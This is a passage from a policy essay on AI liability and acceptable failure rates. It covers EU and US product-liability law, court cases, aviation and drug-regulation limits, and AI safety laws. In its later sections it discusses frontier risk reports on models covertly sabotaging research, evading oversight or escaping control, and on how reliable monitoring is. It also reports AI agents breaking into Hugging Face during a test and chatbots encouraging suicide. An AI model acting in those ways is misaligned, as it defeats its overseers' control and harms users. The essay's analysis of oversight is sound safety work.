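Member states have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had no government bill before parliament on December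 4. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, the patient would have to rely on the old one, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-the-art defense, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the presumption, although the directive does not clearly allow this.

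In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct involving AI. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, but the center-right replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Compliance and known risks

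Levy suggests that a certified failure rate could become a legal benchmark, as accepted risk levels have in aviation and medicine, but does not settle how this would affect liability. Existing law gives a developer only limited protection for meeting a standard. American courts treat compliance as evidence of care or of a safe design, but a jury can still find against the developer. Breaking a mandatory safety rule usually hurts a defense more than obeying it helps. Likewise, under the EU directive, breaking a relevant rule creates a presumption of defect, while compliance is a complete defense only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

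Courts have sometimes found an entire profession's practice too lax. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. Doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 had the disease. The court thought the test so cheap and harmless that she should have had it anyway. By the Hand formula, a $5 test for a disease that rare is worth giving if it prevents an average loss of more than $125,000 per case.

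The main American exception covers medical devices that have gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims that such a device was unsafe. Most medical software reaches the market through a simpler process, based on its similarity to an existing product, and that process generally doesn't block these claims.

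A certificate also records a residual risk, the risk that remains after all precautions. A developer that certifies at most 1 miss in 1,000 and expects 100,000 patients knows there could be 100 misses. The patient's lawyer might present this as a decision to let people die.

The best-known precedent for that argument is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). A Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected it in collisions at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount,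 criticizing Ford for weighing lives against profits.

That criticism is hard to reconcile with the Hand formula, under which companies are expected to weigh costs against injuries. Ford's position was particularly bad because it knew of a specific fault and a cheap remedy. A triage developer would be in much the same position if it calculated that a $50 check would save $100 per patient and then left the check out. Rejecting a $150 check with the same saving would be reasonable under the formula, but might still anger a jury. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies more severely when the companies had analyzed the costs and benefits of a safety measure before rejecting it.

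*Operationalising Extended Cognition* would measure what a company knows by how quickly and reliably its systems could have established a fact. The score is:

(1 − error rate) / (1 + search time / reference time)

Suppose an AI search of the developer's logs could reveal in one hour that the system often misses heart attacks in diabetics. The search fails to find the right records 2% of the time, misdescribes them 5% of the time, and checks them wrongly 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, the total error rate is 7.8%. With a reference time of 24 hours, the score is about 0.88. If a court set the threshold for knowledge at 0.8, the developer would count as knowing about the problem, even if nobody had run the search. An error-free 30-day manual review would score only 0.03.

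This is closer to what lawyers call constructive knowledge, meaning what someone ought to have known, than to actual knowledge. A developer that deliberately avoided a quick search would look worse than one whose search would have taken a month, which seems right. But the result depends on a reference time and a threshold that somebody has to choose. Punitive damages also usually require more than a failure to look, and an engineer's email warning about diabetic patients would be better evidence for them than any score.

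Refusing to test is unlikely to protect a developer, because a court can treat the lack of testing as carelessness. The developer is in the strongest position if it measures how often the system fails, investigates those failures, and records why it adopted or rejected each remedy.

### Tesla and OpenAI

*Benavides v. Tesla* suggests that a good average safety record may do little to protect a manufacturer from liability. In 2019, a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla one third responsible, making its share of the compensation about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

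Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed, and that it exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla regularly publishes figures showing that cars using Autopilot travel further between crashes than the average American car. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, so the figures are weak evidence of its safety on a road that ends at a junction. They also do not rebut the claim that Tesla could have blocked the system on unsuitable roads, which US safety investigators had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers do. As in *Grimshaw*, the plaintiffs could point to a specific danger and an available way to prevent it.

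The state lawsuits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Eight attorneys general sued in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users.

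OpenAI's own measurements could help either side. In October 2025, the company reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI could present this as evidence of care, because it had measured a problem and reduced it. The states could reply that the company had been offering a model that failed the company's own test nearly a quarter of the time. Because the test conversations were deliberately hard, neither percentage measures how the model performs in ordinary use.

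Even a very low rate of harmful replies matters when a product has so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If 1 in 1,000 of them received a harmful reply, that would affect 1,200 people a week. Whether the company can honestly call such a product safe depends partly on what it tells the public about those failures.

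California's suit, filed in November 2026, is more like an ordinary allegation of carelessness. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and the state alleges that this was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A low rate of such incidents across all tests would be a weak defense if the company could have isolated the agents from the internet at little expense.

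### A competent human or the best available system

Whether a failure rate looks good depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the triage system misses 1 emergency per 1,000 patients, nurses miss 3 per 1,000, and a rival system misses 1 per 2,000. The developer will want the system compared with nurses, while the patient will want it compared with the rival.

The courts in *Boston Scientific* and *Hastings* compared products with other products because no person can do the work of a pacemaker or an artificial hip. Driverless cars and triage systems replace people, so it is natural to compare them with people, and Waymo's crash record shows how favorable that comparison can be to the product. But comparing products with people becomes a less demanding test as technology improves, because a system that was far better than a nurse when it came out may later be the worst on the market.

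The best available system would be too strict a benchmark if the law ignored price. If the rival costs $30 more per patient and saves $100 by preventing half of the misses, it is strong evidence of a reasonable alternative design, but not if it costs $150 more. Under the EU directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. For software, however, the period for judging defectiveness can extend until the manufacturer gives up control, so a developer that can still send updates may have to keep up with what people are entitled to expect.

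The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that courts judge a computer that replaces a person by the standard of a reasonable person. Once computers are safer and in common use, he would hold people to the computer's standard instead. A nurse who overrode an AI triage system might then have to explain why she trusted her own judgment. A human benchmark is harder to choose for chatbots, because a person in distress might otherwise have talked to a therapist, a friend or nobody.

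Comparing averages also gives an AI system an advantage that a nurse does not have. A nurse who ignores a patient's crushing chest pain can be negligent even if she made no other mistake in 20 years. If courts excused the same mistake by the system because it misses fewer emergencies than nurses do, the patient could recover damages from a careless nurse but not from the system's developer.

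## Acceptable risk in regulation

The court in the patient's lawsuit has to determine what happened to one man. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the triage system has to consider everyone the system will rank, and needs to know how many failures are acceptable.

The burden of proof often differs as well. An injured patient has to prove his claim, whereas a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Suppose a regulator permits at most 1 missed emergency in 1,000 patients, and a developer tests its system on 3,000. If the system misses none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is just below the limit, and the developer has shown compliance. If it misses seven or more, the 95% lower bound is above the limit, and the regulator could show noncompliance. With one to six misses, neither side can prove its point at that confidence level, so whoever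 has the burden loses. A system that misses emergencies at exactly the permitted rate would fall in this range about 92% of the time.

### Aircraft and one in a billion

Aviation regulators require catastrophic system failures, the kind that would probably destroy an airliner, to be "extremely improbable". Their guidance puts this at no more than about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure. The figure comes from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

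(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

No feasible amount of testing could confirm such a rate, so manufacturers work out which combinations of broken parts would cause a catastrophe and multiply the failure rates of those parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Because the parts may not be as independent as the engineers think, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure, however improbable, could be catastrophic.

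Levy is right that aviation sets a numerical target for each critical function, but nobody shows by sampling that the software meets it, and this analysis assigns software no failure probability. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not treat any available method as reliable enough to measure software failure rates as low as those targets. It instead requires developers of the most critical programs to trace every requirement to the code, test each condition that affects a decision, and have other people check the work.

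Levy also repeats a statement from 2011 that no commercial crash had been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have crashed since, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software did what its specification required, but it relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings. Boeing had wrongly expected pilots to correct unwanted activation of this software quickly, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic, and a less serious rating carries a weaker numerical target.

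### Medicines

Drug regulators use numerical limits mainly to control how often they approve drugs that don't work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally wanted two successful trials, each with a result so favorable that a useless drug would produce it at most 2.5% of the time. Such a drug would pass both trials at most about once in 1,600 attempts. This standard doesn't limit side effects, and the agency accepts more serious ones when the benefit is greater. In 1989 it approved clozapine for severe schizophrenia, with regular blood tests, although about 1 patient in 100 developed a dangerous blood disorder. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhea, after it blocked the bowels of about 1 infant in 10,000.

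When a new treatment competes with an existing one, regulators can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new treatment may be worse. The FDA applied a similar margin to the safety of diabetes drugs in 2008, after reports that one such drug caused heart attacks. It told manufacturers to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in patients taking a new drug with the rate in a control group. The upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8 before approval and eventually below 1.3. If a drug doesn't change the risk, a trial needs about 122 of these events for a 90% chance of meeting the first limit, and about 611 for the second. Patients could therefore get the drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence. In 2020, the agency proposed dropping the fixed limits, after large trials had generally found no added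 risk.

A health regulator could treat the triage system in the same way. Suppose nurses miss 3 emergencies per 1,000 patients, and the regulator would accept at most 1 more. If the system is as good as the nurses, a trial would need about 63,000 patients in each group for a 90% chance of passing at the usual 2.5% significance level. The regulator would also have to keep comparing new systems with nurses, because if it let each one be slightly worse than the one before, the miss rate could rise with every generation even though every system had passed.

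### British limits and the duty to do more

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, combines numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. It suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is almost always intolerable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

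The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), where the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a triage developer could reject a $150 check that prevents an average loss of $100 per patient. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than twice the benefit, the developer would have to add the check. The regulator has not fixed a single ratio, but in a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

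Suppose the triage system misses an emergency in 1 of every 1,000 patients, and 1 miss in 20 is fatal. Someone who goes to the hospital every five years faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is in the middle range. The developer would still have to look for affordable improvements, even if a certificate showed that the system met its limit. But the British figures were meant for hazards that work imposes on people. A sick patient is already in danger and might be in more danger without the system, so a health regulator could not simply copy those figures.

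### The benzene case

American judges have required an agency to estimate a risk without saying how much risk is too much. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level was safe and chose the lowest one it thought industry could afford.

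The Court struck down the new limit. A plurality of the justices held that the agency must first find a "significant risk" of harm to health (Washington Legal Foundation, 2020). According to the summary in ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", though enough to support the old limit.

The plurality used the civil standard of proof, so OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The justices gave two examples to explain "significant". If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water were one in a billion, the risk would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million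 times the first, and the justices declined to set a threshold between them. They said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions where the science was uncertain.

In 1987, OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure to 1 part per million would cause about 10. It adopted the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had rejected. The agency has since treated a risk of 1 death in 1,000 over a working lifetime as clearly significant, so a figure that the Court gave as an example has nearly become a regulatory threshold.

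Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the decision left workers to bear the risk whenever scientists could not yet estimate it. His objection would also apply to AI, because a developer could benefit from not measuring a new system's risk if an agency had to prove that the risk was significant before restricting the system. Requiring the developer to prove that the risk was acceptable would instead keep the system off the market when those measurements were missing.

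### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts the burden on the developer but doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. Article 9 requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable". It also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Levy notes that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take.

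The Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, so the developer would have these duties. It would have to choose a threshold before testing, but could choose 1 miss in 100 patients, pass easily, and argue that the figure was appropriate. An authority that disagreed would have no official figure to cite.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties apply, a patient cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption of defect in the new product liability directive.

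Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. Developers who follow an official European standard can presume that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. Even the finished standards may not contain failure rates. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Levy describes current AI standards as almost exclusively about process.

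### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. None of these laws sets a maximum probability of harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophe numerically, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to one. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this may discourage precise claims, because a regulator can more easily prove that "at most 1 in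 10,000" is false than that "low" is.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This ban would have forced courts to decide how much risk is unreasonable, but the final version dropped it.

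The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them accurately. Without an agreed limit, the auditor has no fixed standard for deciding whether the results are good enough.

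A developer that writes its own framework also has a reason to promise little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have replaced much state law with federal rules.

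### A certificate with an official failure rate

Levy and his co-author, Gadi Perl, want a public authority to set a limit on the acceptable failure rate. The developer would then use RoMA to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if the bound was no higher than that limit.

They do not say how the authority should choose the figure, only that it must do so publicly and be able to defend its choice to the people affected. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which accepts a certain number of accidents. They think AI often takes over tasks, such as emergency triage, that have no agreed failure rate and no accident record to derive one from. That seems too pessimistic about triage. Hospitals could measure how often nurses miss emergencies and start from there, much as aviation regulators started from past accidents. A starting point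 would be much harder to find for a chatbot that millions of people ask about all kinds of subjects.

Levy and Perl suggest that standards organizations turn agreed risk figures into technical rules. These organizations have the expertise, but engineers from the affected companies do much of the work, so patients might reasonably want a health authority to choose the figure.

Their worked example is an automatic braking system that must recognize pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

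(share of time with glare × failure rate in glare) + (the same for scratches) + (the same for noise) ≤ 1 / 1,000,000,000

Suppose glare is present 1% of the time, scratches 0.1% and noise always. If each condition gets a third of the allowance, the system may fail 1,000 times as often with a scratched lens as with ordinary noise. The average failure rate over all cars would be acceptable, but the owner of a car with a scratched camera would be in much greater danger. If scratched lenses are ten times as common as the regulator estimated, the total failure rate is four times the limit.

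The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates failures per altered image. If the camera analyzes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, one failure in a billion images would mean a failure about every 9,300 hours, if failures were independent. To meet the hourly limit, the system could fail on only about 1 image in 100 trillion. A real system would probably combine several images before deciding whether to brake, so one error might do no harm. The regulator would then need to know how often errors occur in a row.

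Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for the braking system, and no feasible number of samples could confirm a rate that low. They acknowledge that using Hoeffding's inequality could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

The scheme would work much better with less ambitious limits. A health authority could set a limit of 1 missed emergency in 1,000 patients and have an independent body check it on about 3,000 real cases. This would keep the official limit and replace RoMA with a direct count of misses. One to six misses in 3,000 patients would neither confirm nor defeat the original certificate, although Levy and Perl argue that a second test does one or the other. The rules would therefore have to specify in advance who loses in that case.

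### Risk reports without a measured rate

Frontier developers argue about risks that nobody can count in a test, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on such risks that grades its claims in words. For example, it says models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the overall rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

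The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with models deliberately trained to misbehave, tests of the new models, and monitoring records. Many of the claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, because the absence of observed sabotage is reassuring only if the company would have noticed sabotage. A clean record cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by 90% if monitoring would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time, but by only 20% if monitoring would expose it 20% of the time.

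Verbal probabilities also become less informative when an argument combines several of them. Suppose harm requires a model to be misaligned, escape detection and get past the remaining safeguards, and the company calls each step "unlikely" given the previous ones. If "unlikely" means anything from 5% to 20%, the probability of all three is between 0.0125% and 0.8%, so two readers who accept every claim could still disagree about the risk by a factor of 64.

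METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

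The distinction between the conclusion and the support for it would matter a good deal in law, because a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer could reject an application for inadequate evidence even if it thought the risk was probably low. METR's reason would also no longer apply to a more capable model. The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR (2026) had already found in May that the previous report's section on AI systems automating AI research did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

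Anthropic does use a number for that risk. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and the August report concluded that the company had not reached it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than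 the progress it had observed.

### For and against a number

Publishing a limit on acceptable risk makes someone responsible for choosing it. If a health authority permits 1 missed emergency in 1,000 patients, doctors and patients can argue that this is too many, and a developer cannot redefine "acceptable" after a bad test. Buyers can also compare systems tested against the same limit on the same kinds of patients. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticizes AI companies' safety claims as too imprecise to verify or disprove. A failure rate with a stated population and confidence level would be precise enough to check.

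Cotra would have companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence before regulators set limits, so that other scientists can check the conclusions and work toward shared standards. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a company's training may have taught its models only to do well on the available tests. A premature limit could do harm if companies concentrated on what they can count. For example, a developer could meet a limit on harmful replies while a rarer and much worse danger went unmeasured.

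deVadoss, who favors numerical limits, uses a result that shows how serious such gaps can be. Suppose 2% of patients are of kinds that the triage test never included. The system might fail for all of them or for none, and the regulator has to decide without knowing. Whatever rule it follows, even tossing a coin, its decision could on average cost avoidable failures in at least half of that 2%, or 1 patient in 100. That is ten times the 1-in-1,000 limit, and testing more patients of the familiar kinds would not reduce it.

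A limit can also become a target, since a developer that has met it has little reason to improve further, even if it could cheaply halve its miss rate. The British duty to keep reducing risk addresses this but leads to more arguments about what is reasonable. For triage, combining a numerical limit with that duty seems better than using either alone, because misses are common enough to measure and the developer will often know of affordable improvements.

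For catastrophes whose frequency can't be estimated by sampling, regulators could borrow another aviation rule, the ban on designs in which a single failure is catastrophic. A developer might have to show that the failure of any one safeguard, such as a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, would not lead to disaster. Inspectors could check this by switching off each safeguard in turn during a contained test. They would still have to judge whether a capable model could defeat several safeguards in the same way, and even if the remaining safeguards stopped the model in the test, inspectors would not learn how likely such a defeat was.
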